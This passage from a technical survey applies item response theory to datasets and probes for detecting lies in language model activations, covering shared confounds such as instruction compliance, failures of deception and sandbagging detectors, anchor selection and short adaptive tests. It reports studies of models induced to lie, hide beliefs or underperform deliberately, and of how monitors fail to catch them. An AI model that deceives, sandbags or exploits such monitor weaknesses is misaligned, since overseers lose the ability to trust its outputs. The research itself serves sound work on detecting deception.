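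A two-dimensional map has three parameters for each example and three for each probe. Forty probes would provide only 40 answers for locating each example, so individual positions would be very uncertain, and it would be unwise to drop or relabel an example because of its position. Clusters of dozens of examples should be more stable. An analyst could use them to propose groups of examples, then check those groups with a DIF test on new probes.

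## Confounds that all the probes share

In an item analysis, the only evidence about an example is how the available probes did on it and on the other examples. If most of the probes rely on the same confound, their answers agree for the wrong reason, and the few examples where the confound doesn't predict the correct label look very hard or mislabelled. This is the method's main limitation, because those examples may be the only ones in the dataset that can expose the confound.

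### How agreement hides a fault

Suppose a dataset has 100 matched pairs, each with one truthful and one false reply. In 90 pairs, the truthful reply follows the prompt's instructions and the false one breaks them. In the other ten, the reverse is true. Most of the probes detect only whether a reply follows the instructions. A strong probe of this kind picks the reply that follows them 95% of the time, and a weak one does so 70% of the time. One probe tracks truth and picks the truthful reply 80% of the time, whether or not that reply follows the instructions.

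| Probe | 90 ordinary pairs | 10 reversed pairs | All 100 pairs | After deleting the ten | After reversing the ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong compliance probe | 95% | 5% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Weak compliance probe | 70% | 30% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| Truth probe | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |

Among the compliance probes, those with higher total scores do worse on the ten reversed pairs. These pairs therefore have negative discrimination, as mislabeled pairs do, even though their labels are all correct. Deleting them widens the strong compliance probe's lead over the truth probe from 6 points to 15, and flipping their labels widens it to 21. A differential item functioning (DIF) test comparing two training sources would not detect this confound if the probes from both sources had learned compliance.

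The result depends on the share of reversed pairs in the dataset. If it were more than a sixth, the truth probe would have the highest total. If it were half, every compliance probe would score 50%, and a higher total would no longer indicate heavier reliance on compliance.

Some training methods treat examples like these as the most valuable. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes training a classifier, then training again with more weight on the training examples it got wrong. In a set of bird photographs, this favours pictures of waterbirds on land, which break the usual link between bird and background. A list of examples that most probes get wrong can therefore contain both mislabelled examples and valuable counterexamples, and the response matrix doesn't show which are which.

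### Characters who believe false things

Von Klinski and colleagues found shared confounds in real probes for truth and deception. They used 8,916 replies that three language models gave as ordinary assistants and in character. The 15 characters include a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For example, a model asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged says no as an assistant and yes as a conspiracy theorist.

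The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even when the reply suits the character it is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a character. One could object that an actor speaking lines is not lying, so a deception probe has no need to flag them.

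In the original, on-policy data, every false reply follows a character prompt and every true reply follows "You are a helpful assistant.", so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt. The shared-persona test therefore places both replies after the same character prompt. But the true reply then breaks the instruction to stay in character, so the model would be less likely to write it.

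On Llama 3.3 70B, this change cut the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the Did-You-Lie probe from 0.901 to 0.328. The true replies in this test are off-policy, but that alone does not explain the fall. When both replies were placed after the assistant prompt, the false ones were off-policy instead, and the instruction-pair probe scored 0.819 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.991. The direction of the confounds matters more, because after the assistant prompt the true reply is again both the obedient and the likely one.

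### Three reversed confounds

To find out what the probes were relying on, the researchers wrote three more tests, each pairing a different property with the false answer instead of the true one.

The likelihood test is a game in which false answers earn points. The researchers confirmed for every example that, after many rounds with mostly false answers, the model gives the false answer to the next question a higher probability than the true one. In the persona-belief test, they prompt the model to play a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. The true answer contradicts her belief without breaking an instruction. The compliance test requires a particular format, such as square brackets. For the question 7 + 6, the true answer is in the wrong format, (13), and the false answer is in the right one, [11].

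The next table gives the probes' AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranked every false answer as more honest than every true one. The eight earlier probes take up nine rows because the researchers tested two versions of the probe trained on true and false statements.

| Training data | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
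| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-playing | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
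| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Every earlier probe scored below chance on compliance except the one built from the question "Are you being deceptive?". Its developers had reversed its sign because that worked better in their own tests, but here the reversal makes it rank most lies in the on-policy data as honest. With the sign changed back, it would score 0.804 on-policy and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

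The earlier probes all make this mistake, even though their training data ranges from a single question to almost 130,000 replies. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to be honest in training, so a dishonest reply usually also breaks a rule that the model has learned to follow.

The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statement as the "statements in chats" probe, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely. For example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to every question, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the researchers label "Yes" as honest. Adding these questions to training data on the same two topics, cities and translations, raised the compliance AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975. As the researchers acknowledge, the compliance score is unsurprising because they designed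 the training data to separate truth from compliance. The shared-persona score is better evidence, since the training data contains no characters.

### One probe changes the verdict

The table can show how much an item statistic depends on the choice of probes. Suppose an analyst treats the whole compliance test as one item and each probe's on-policy AUROC as its score on the rest of the dataset. A negative correlation between the probes' compliance-test scores and their on-policy AUROCs would suggest wrong labels, and a positive one would suggest a hard but valid item.

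| Probes in the analysis | Correlation of on-policy and compliance AUROC |
|---|---|
| All ten | −0.30 |
| Without the inverted probe | +0.46 |
| All ten, with the inverted probe's sign changed back | +0.47 |
| Without the new probe | −0.69 |
| Without the inverted probe and the new probe | +0.43 |

Whether these examples look faulty therefore depends on a single probe. An analyst with only the nine earlier versions would have found a correlation of −0.69, which looks like strong evidence of wrong labels, but changing the sign of one probe would have removed it.

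This illustration uses whole datasets, with one AUROC per test, rather than fitting individual items. Ten probes are too few to establish the sign of either correlation. The approximate 95% range is −0.78 to 0.40 for all ten probes and −0.29 to 0.86 without the inverted one.

A positive correlation would not establish that the examples are labelled correctly either. The nine earlier versions average 0.22 on the compliance test, where guessing would give 0.5, and such a low pass rate is a common sign of a wrong label. Reversing all the labels would raise that average to 0.78 and lower the new probe's score from 1 to 0. We can tell that this would be a mistake only by checking the content of the examples, such as that 7 + 6 is 13.

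The confound's frequency varies by language model. On Gemma 3 27B, two of the nine earlier versions scored above chance on compliance, and on Gemma 4 31B five did. The correlation across all ten probes is about +0.1 on both models. The same valid examples could therefore look mislabelled when analysed with Llama probes but only uninformative with Gemma probes.

### When probes meet new data

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which contain few negations. On scientific facts left out of the training data, the probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned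 a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. If all the respondents in an item response analysis were probes like these, the negated facts would look mislabelled.

Bürger and colleagues later trained on affirmative and negated statements together in *Truth is Universal*, which reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Both versions of the statement probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table are trained this way, yet they score 0.070 and 0.105 on compliance, so combining the two kinds of statement removed one confound but left another.

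Style can be a confound too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles had average AUROCs of 0.979–0.983 on styles that were not in their training data. The deception was therefore still detectable in the activations, and the original training data had been too narrow.

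The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned on models' own lies had a similar weakness. Their AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and about 0.70–0.75 on others, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

A probe may do worse on new data even if it did not rely on a confound, because the new examples might require a second ability or their labels might follow a different definition of deception. A more specific check is to use examples on which a sound detector should find nothing. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues did this for detectors that use embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) to look for deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed replies from different models, but 2% when all the replies came from the same model. They could also distinguish one model's honest replies from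 another's, so they had learned which model wrote the text.

Good transfer can also mislead if the training and test data share a confound. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000. But every subject used the same template for inducing lies, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template. In a response matrix, such examples would look easy and valid for every group of probes.

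### Choosing anchors by content

A defender of item analysis can reply that researchers don't have to rely on the majority of probes. They can add examples designed to break known confounds, along with probes they have good reason to trust, and use both as anchors for the rest of the analysis.

This works well in the invented dataset at the start of the section. A compliance probe with the same 80% total as the truth probe would pass only 12.5% of the reversed pairs, whereas the truth probe passes 80%. The odds ratio is 28, so a DIF test could detect the difference with roughly six independent probes of each kind. The test can reveal the confound because some of the probes no longer share it. But DIF only shows that the groups differ, so the analyst needs examples whose labels are certain to know which group is right.

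Choosing the anchors from the response data would bring the problem back. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items, of which three are fair and two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If the analyst wrongly uses the item with the 0.8 advantage as the anchor, that item appears fair, the three fair items appear to disadvantage the group by 0.8, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so collecting more responses cannot reveal the mistake.

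A common solution is to assume that most items are fair and treat the median difference as zero. In this example the median is 0, so the method gives the right answer. If the differences were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two fair items would look biased. Wallin and Huang list widespread bias in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods that don't use anchors chosen in advance.

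Choosing anchors from the data can fail quickly. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulated 61 language-model configurations answering 315 safety prompts in ten languages, with a known share of biased prompts. It then used a DIF statistic to choose the 40 prompts that looked most stable as anchors. The table gives the percentage of those anchors that were biased.

| Biased prompts in the dataset | Anchors chosen at random | Chosen by the statistic, biases in both directions | Chosen by the statistic, biases in one direction |
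|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 24–25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

The statistic found good anchors when the biases largely cancelled out, even with half the prompts biased, but it did worse than random choice when the biases all pointed the same way. A confound like compliance is closer to the second case, because it helps the same probes on every ordinary example. Anchors for probes therefore need to come from the design of the examples.

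### How far the anchors help

Von Klinski and colleagues' results allow a rough test of anchors designed this way, with the three confounder tests as the anchors and the shared-persona test as the new problem. If the anchors measured a general ability to track truth, probes that did well on them should also do well on the shared-persona test. The table gives the correlations across the nine earlier versions, with each probe's on-policy AUROC as a comparison.

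| Language model | Average of the three confounder tests and shared-persona AUROC | On-policy and shared-persona AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.14 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.17 | +0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.24 | +0.03 |

Scores on the confounder tests barely predicted performance on the new problem. Changing the inverted probe's sign back on Llama moves the correlation only from −0.14 to +0.06. With only nine probes, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, and a plain average of three tests is a crude measure of ability. The new probe's AUROC is at least 0.900 in every evaluation for all three models, but its builders had these confounds in mind.

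The failures of individual probes are more informative than the correlations. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood and persona-belief tests and 0.990 on the compliance test, but only 0.171 on the shared-persona test. An analyst who used the first three tests to choose which probes to trust would have included this one. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain.

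DolusChat shows the opposite problem on Llama. Its probe scored only 0.032 on the compliance test but 0.901 on the shared-persona test, although the true reply breaks an instruction in both. Putting a number in the wrong kind of brackets may be a different kind of disobedience from stepping out of character, so an anchor test can be much narrower than its name suggests.

If we trust a probe because it passes the confounder examples, its success on them isn't evidence that those examples are sound. With the nine earlier versions included and the inverted sign left as it was, it would take four copies of the new probe to bring the correlation on Llama above zero, but those copies would still be only one piece of evidence. We need an independent reason to trust the probe, such as training data that separates truth from the confound, or success on a kind of example that wasn't used to choose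 it.

The models that Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned to hide beliefs could supply such examples, but these would cover only part of the problem because the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

Researchers can also look for confounds inside the probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a judge model read the examples that most and least activated each direction in a set, then picked the directions that seemed to express deception in general. Probes restricted to those directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice of directions on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. The directions weighted most heavily by the original probes seemed to encode surface features of their training data. This method relies on the judge recognising the confound rather than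 on agreement between probes.

In an item analysis, it is safest to group the confounder examples into a separate, named scale for each confound and score every probe on each scale. If a few dozen of these examples were mixed into a large dataset, they would barely affect the total scores and would probably be among the first flagged. Their labels should rest on facts that a reader can verify, so that a reviewer has grounds to keep the flagged examples. It also makes sense to withhold at least one kind of confounder example from everyone who trains or selects the trusted probes. If the shared-persona test had not been withheld, it could not have exposed the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4.

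## Which test examples are informative and which are redundant

A test example helps to compare two probes only if they have different chances of getting it right. Good probes get nearly all easy examples right, so easy examples hardly help to rank them. Near-copies also add little, because a probe usually gets them all right or all wrong. Item response theory can measure both problems, and it has been used to build short language-model benchmarks whose results come close to those of much longer ones. Short tests for probes would save less than these benchmarks do, and could leave out whole kinds of lie.

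### How much one example contributes

Item information measures how much an answer reveals about the ability of the probe that gave it. For an item with right and wrong answers, it is the squared slope of the item's curve divided by the variance of the answer, P(1 − P). A steep slope means that a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, P. The variance is the noise in a single answer. In the 2PL, the slope is aP(1 − P), so:

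information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5. An item is therefore most informative for probes whose ability equals its difficulty, and its peak information is a²/4. That peak is 0.5625 for an item with a = 1.5 and 0.0625 for one with a = 0.5, so nine of the weaker items provide as much information as one of the stronger. Published values can differ widely from these. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, gives a peak of 1.63 for a = 1.5 because its formula multiplies a by a traditional scaling constant of 1.7.

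Because the formula squares a, an item with a = −1.5 has the same information as one with a = 1.5. A mislabelled example can have a negative a and still look highly informative, so the analyst should check labels before choosing examples this way. Squaring also magnifies errors in a. In the earlier illustration with 40 probes, the 25 items that looked best had an average estimated discrimination of 1.8 and a true discrimination of 1, so their calculated information would be more than three times the true value.

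### From single items to a whole test

If the items are locally independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of a probe's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. At θ = 0, twenty items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 have a total of 20 × 0.5625 = 11.25, so the standard error is about 0.30. The table shows the results for stronger probes, and its last column adds a guessing floor of 0.5, as for matched pairs.

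| Ability θ | Chance of passing each item, no guessing | Test information, no guessing | Standard error, no guessing | Standard error, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11.25 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.71 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.03 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.43 | 2.03 |

With guessing, the information formula becomes a² × (1 − P)/P × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]². At θ = 0, a guessing floor of c = 0.5 cuts the information by two-thirds, so three matched pairs give as much information as one equally discriminating item that a probe cannot guess. Tan shows that guessing also moves the peak towards stronger probes. For these items, it moves from θ = 0 to about 0.32.

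At θ = 3, the standard error of 1.43 is larger than the difference between most pairs of probes in an ordinary sample. Reducing it to 0.30 would take about 460 of these items, but only twenty with b = 3. Only the gap between θ and b matters, so twenty items with b = −3 measure an average probe just as badly.

A test set that every probe passes cannot rank good probes, because they all get the same score however much their abilities differ. On the twenty items without guessing, a probe at θ = 3 gets a perfect score 80% of the time, and one at θ = 2 does so 38% of the time. Without a prior, the best-fitting ability for a perfect score is infinite. With the usual bell-shaped prior, every probe with a perfect score gets an estimate of about 1.8, which depends only on the prior and the items.

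The perfect held-out scores in *Geometric Evolution Maps* don't distinguish the probes that earned them, and adding more examples of the same kind would do little to help. The probes' raw scores might still differ, since one probe could place honest and deceptive replies further apart than another, but a wider gap on easy examples does not show that a probe will do better on hard ones.

### How many examples it takes to separate two probes

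Before anyone applied item information to probes, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the data requirements of probing* how large a probing dataset must be to show that one set-up beats another. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first probe alone is right on n₁ examples and the second alone on n₂, the test statistic is (n₁ − n₂)²/(n₁ + n₂). They estimated power, the chance of detecting a real difference, by repeatedly sampling from the test data, and aimed for a power of at least 0.8.

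The number of test examples needed varied widely with the comparison. In a task that involved detecting swapped words, 256 examples were enough to distinguish the language model BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, where accuracy differed by roughly 13 percentage points. To distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, on recognising a sentence's tense, 1,024 examples were too few and 4,096 were enough. Even 16,384 were too few to distinguish a logistic probe from a small neural network on the swapped-words task, where the difference was about one percentage point.

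Zhu and colleagues also proposed a formula that recommends a training set size from a small pilot study. For BERT and GloVe, it recommended about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot. In practice 16,384 were enough, so the formula's recommendations are safe but far too large for planning a budget, and the simulated power is more useful.

Their method treats all new examples as interchangeable, but the number needed depends on how much information each item provides. Suppose two probes are at θ = 2 and θ = 3, and every item has a = 1.5. If the items have b = 0, the probes pass 95% and 99% of them, and McNemar's test needs about 340 items for a power of 0.8. If the items have b = 2.5, the probes pass 32% and 68%, and about 32 items are enough. An analyst who knows only that a pilot study found a small difference might therefore collect ten times as many examples as they would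 need with harder ones.

### Near-copies and the Q3 statistic

An example can be redundant because it is too easy, too hard or too weakly discriminating for the probes of interest. Such an example may become useful with different probes. A near-copy of another example is redundant for every group of probes, but the information formula does not account for this because it assumes local independence.

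Suppose the twenty items are ten distinct items, each included twice. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.30 at θ = 0, but the second copies add no information. The true information is therefore 5.625, and the true standard error is about 0.42.

Copies can also make a poor item look good. In the invented table of six probes and four items, item 4 had an item-rest correlation of zero. Adding an exact copy of item 4 to the test raises that correlation to 0.41, because the rest of the test then contains the same answers. Someone who picks the items that look most discriminating in a small test may therefore be picking duplicates. The effect shrinks as the test gets longer, unless the groups of copies grow with it.

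The usual way to find such pairs is the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It has three steps:

1. Fit an item response model, and calculate each probe's expected chance of success on each item.
2. Subtract this chance from the actual answer, 1 or 0, to get a residual. A probe with an 82% chance has a residual of 0.18 if it passes and −0.82 if it fails.
3. For each pair of items, correlate the residuals across all the probes.

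Exact copies have a Q3 of 1. Unrelated items usually have a slightly negative Q3 because the ability estimates come from the same answers, so a probe that does better than expected on some items has to do worse than expected on others.

In practice, near-copies often have residual correlations well below 1. *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, a study of a health questionnaire, reports a residual correlation of 0.48 between an item about trouble doing all one's usual work and another about trouble doing all the work one feels one should do. The highest value, 0.70, was between two items about managing money and making payments online. Their wording is less alike, so a search for similar text would probably have missed that pair.

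There is no agreed cut-off for Q3. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published studies using cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7. They simulated tests of 10 to 20 independent items and found that the largest Q3 expected by chance depends on the numbers of items and respondents. As a rough guide, they say that a value more than 0.2 above the average for all item pairs suggests dependence, and that pairs of independent items seldom exceed the average by 0.3. They prefer to set a cut-off for each dataset by simulating data from the fitted model.

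Their guide does not apply to a few dozen probes, because their simulations started at 200 respondents. With 40 independent probes and 371 unrelated items, roughly 2,000 of the 68,635 item pairs would have a Q3 more than 0.3 above the average, and the largest would be about 0.6 above it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats criteria for grading a model's replies as items, has a similar problem with 48 attempts per prompt. It notes that Q3 is biased at that size and compares its Q3 values with simulated ones.

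Naming the suspicious pairs in advance makes links much easier to detect. Christensen and colleagues illustrate this with teachers' ratings of 566 children on nine symptoms of hyperactivity. When no pair had been singled out beforehand, the largest Q3 had to exceed 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, but for a pair named in advance the threshold was only about 0.06. The builder of a probing dataset usually knows which examples share a template, a fact or a scenario, and can also average Q3 over all the pairs within each group to reduce noise.

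Two items can have a high Q3 (correlated residuals) because they are redundant or because both depend on a second ability, as role-playing lies might in a dataset made mostly of factual lies. Merging or deleting the role-playing examples would remove a kind of lie from the test. A cut-off that is too high for some of the probes can also make Q3 positive among deceptive examples and negative between deceptive and honest ones. Reading the examples usually shows which explanation fits.

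### Templated facts and reused facts

Nobody appears to have measured Q3 on probes' answers, so we don't know how strongly templated examples depend on one another. Even weak dependence matters in large groups. The formula used earlier for related probes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives roughly how many independent items k equally informative items are worth when their residuals have an average correlation of r. With r = 0.1, fifty statements about cities count as about 8.5 independent items. Six such topics, with 300 statements in total, count as about 51, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

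Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. Fifty statements about cities are good evidence that a probe works on statements of that kind. But if the claim is about factual statements in general, anything specific to the city template counts as noise, and statements on new topics would help more than statements about more cities.

Pairs with opposite labels can have a strongly negative Q3. For example, "The city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" and its negated version will have one if some probes rely on familiar word pairings and others react in the opposite way. The two statements are not redundant, because using both exposes a weakness that would not show up with either one alone.

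When a dataset reuses a fact under an honest and a deceptive instruction, the fact's wording can make a probe get one version right and the other wrong. Suppose the wording raises one probe's scores to 0.55 for the honest version and 0.85 for the deceptive one, and lowers another probe's scores to 0.15 and 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first probe gets only the deceptive version right, and the second gets only the honest version right. Both still rank the pair correctly, because they score the deceptive version higher. Treating the pair as one item removes the effect of the wording and avoids counting one fact as two independent tests.

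If the same fact appears under two different pairs of instructions, the two resulting matched pairs share a text and are more likely to have a positive Q3. The analyst can delete one if it is nearly an exact copy of the other. Otherwise it is better to group them into one unit and score it 0, 1 or 2. Testers use the word testlet for a group of items that share a source, such as several questions about one reading passage. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* explains that ignoring testlets exaggerates a test's precision and biases the estimates of difficulty and discrimination, and that one remedy is to treat each testlet as a single item with several possible scores.

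In the hyperactivity data, combining linked symptoms gave a better fit and more test information than deleting them. Combining keeps all the content, but the analyst no longer gets a separate difficulty for each example. For templated facts, one unit could combine all the versions of a single fact. Combining a whole topic into one unit would leave too few units to compare.

### Short tests on safety benchmarks

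Once the items have information values, an analyst can build a short fixed test from the items most informative over the range of abilities that matters. An adaptive test instead starts with an estimate of each respondent's ability, gives the item most informative at that level, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both on their safety benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, they used three-quarters of the language models to estimate the item parameters and choose the items, then tested the remaining quarter. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of items of each size, with the same number from each benchmark. They had found three abilities, and their fixed tests use 25 items for each, under 2% of the items in total.

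| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items did better on all three, but random items already did quite well. If random error falls with the square root of the number of items, the 25 chosen items were about as accurate as 44, 34 and 27 random ones.

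Adaptive tests helped more when they were very short. On three benchmarks, using about ten adaptive items cut the test length by 97–99% and estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92–0.94 with the full rankings. The advantage over random items fell to 4–21% at 25 items, and at 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage probably shrinks because the full score counts every item equally, and a random sample represents the full set better than the most informative items do.

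The choice of what to measure mattered more than the method of selecting items. One benchmark rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models tend to do badly on it. With 25 random items, reversing that benchmark's score before averaging all eight benchmarks raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. No item-selection method raised the correlation for the original average by as much. A probe score that mixes several kinds of deception could have the same problem, which is another reason to define separate scales before removing items.

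Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 language models and stopped each test when the calculated standard error fell below a chosen level. The gains again varied by benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, an average of 41 adaptively chosen items gave an error of 0.157 on the ability scale, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, which also tests everyday reasoning, 70 adaptive items gave an error of 0.155, only slightly better than the 0.167 for 100 random items.

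These errors are also larger than the stopping rule implies. The tests were meant to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.08. Part of the gap may come from using different estimation methods for the short and full tests, and part from overestimating the discrimination of some items. Anyone who builds a short test should therefore check its precision on respondents left out of the calibration, rather than rely on the calculated standard error.

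Asking a language model thousands of questions takes a lot of compute, but once its activations for each reply are stored, running another linear probe on them takes almost none. An adaptive test of ten examples would therefore save very little compute when evaluating a new probe. A short test is more useful when each example needs careful human review, or when every new language model has to generate its own lies.

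### What a short test leaves out

A small test set is most likely to miss rare kinds of deception. If 2% of a dataset's examples belong to one kind, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. FIBS has 28 families of transcripts, so any 25-example test must leave out at least three families.

Choosing examples by information can be worse than choosing them at random, because valid examples of a rare kind may have low or negative discrimination. Before fitting their model, Li and colleagues removed items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. In the invented dataset where most probes detected compliance, that rule would have removed all ten pairs that exposed the confound.

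Li and colleagues recommend content balancing, or fixing the share of the test given to each subject. For deception probes, this could mean setting a minimum number of examples for each named kind of lie and each known confound. Ten matched pairs are enough to detect a complete failure, since a probe performing at chance gets nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Showing that one working probe is slightly better than another takes far more pairs.

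Easy examples can also expose serious faults in a probe, a use that their information value does not reflect. If every current probe detects a plain lie about a well-known fact, that example cannot help rank them, but a later probe that misses it has a serious fault. A dataset for approving a monitor should therefore keep some easy examples that a dataset for ranking probes could drop.

The items that suit today's probes may not suit new ones. Li and colleagues calibrated one benchmark on models released before May 2024 and then tested later models. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.091 when they left out one family of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their short tests may not remain informative for future models. They also warn that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that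 the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in use.

The change could be larger for probes, because a new language model changes the activations as well as the probe. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports that item difficulties in translated benchmarks agreed better between Indo-European languages than between other pairs. A short test for Llama probes might likewise work for a closely related model but fail for a distantly related one. Checking this requires the full dataset, so the builder should keep it and run it again whenever the language model or the source of the probes' training data changes.

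## Whether item statistics help choose training examples

No published study appears to have used item statistics to choose a probe's training examples. An example that distinguishes good probes from bad ones may do little to improve a probe trained on it. The closest evidence suggests that covering many kinds of example and breaking confounds matter more than difficulty or discrimination. Item statistics can still help identify which training labels to check first.

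### Information about ability and information about weights

Item information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much an answer helps to estimate a finished probe's ability. During training, the unknowns are the probe's weights, and an example is useful if it helps to determine them.

For a logistic probe, let x be the example's activations, w the weights, y the label (1 or 0) and p the probability that the probe gives to the positive label. The log of the probability of the observed label is:

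y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)x. Taking the slope again and reversing the sign gives the example's information about the weights:

information about the weights = p(1 − p)xxᵀ

The term xxᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is x_i times x_j. As in the item formula, an example contributes little when p is close to 0 or 1. The direction of x also matters, because an example is informative only about the combination of weights that determines its own score. If all the training examples point along one line, they leave every other combination undetermined, no matter how many examples there are. The label does not appear in the formula, so by this measure a mislabelled example is as informative as a correctly labelled one.

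Suppose activations had only two entries, one for whether a reply is true and one for whether it follows the prompt's instructions. In 40 training examples, the true replies all comply (1, 1) and the false ones all disobey (−1, −1). The two entries always match, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight, say 0.5 each. The builder can now add either another true, compliant reply (example A) or a more plainly true reply to a prompt with no instruction to follow or break (example B).

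| Example | Truth | Compliance | Score | p | Information about the sum of the weights | Information about their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The difference between the weights determines whether the probe tracks truth or compliance. Any number of copies of A would leave the difference undetermined, so only the penalty would keep the weights equal. Without the penalty, ten examples like B would let us estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.8.

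An item response model might not distinguish A from B. Every probe that weights truth and compliance equally gives them the same score, so a model fitted to a group of such probes would assign them the same difficulty and discrimination, even if some probes were much stronger than others. Looking for examples on which the probe is unsure only partly solves this. The equal-weight probe gives p = 0.5 to a true reply that disobeys its instruction, at (1, −1), so that reply would stand out. But a probe with weights of 0 for truth and 3 for compliance would give the same reply a 5% chance of being true, and the search would miss it.

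*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a real case of this problem. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give. On a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to play this game, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had a final-layer AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

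The mixed training set also had about twice as many examples (700), and the study did not compare sets of equal size. More ally trials could not have distinguished the two labels, but they might have changed which one the probe tracked. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Von Klinski and colleagues dealt with the same kind of confound by adding questions whose true answer breaks an instruction.

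### Training on a single level of difficulty

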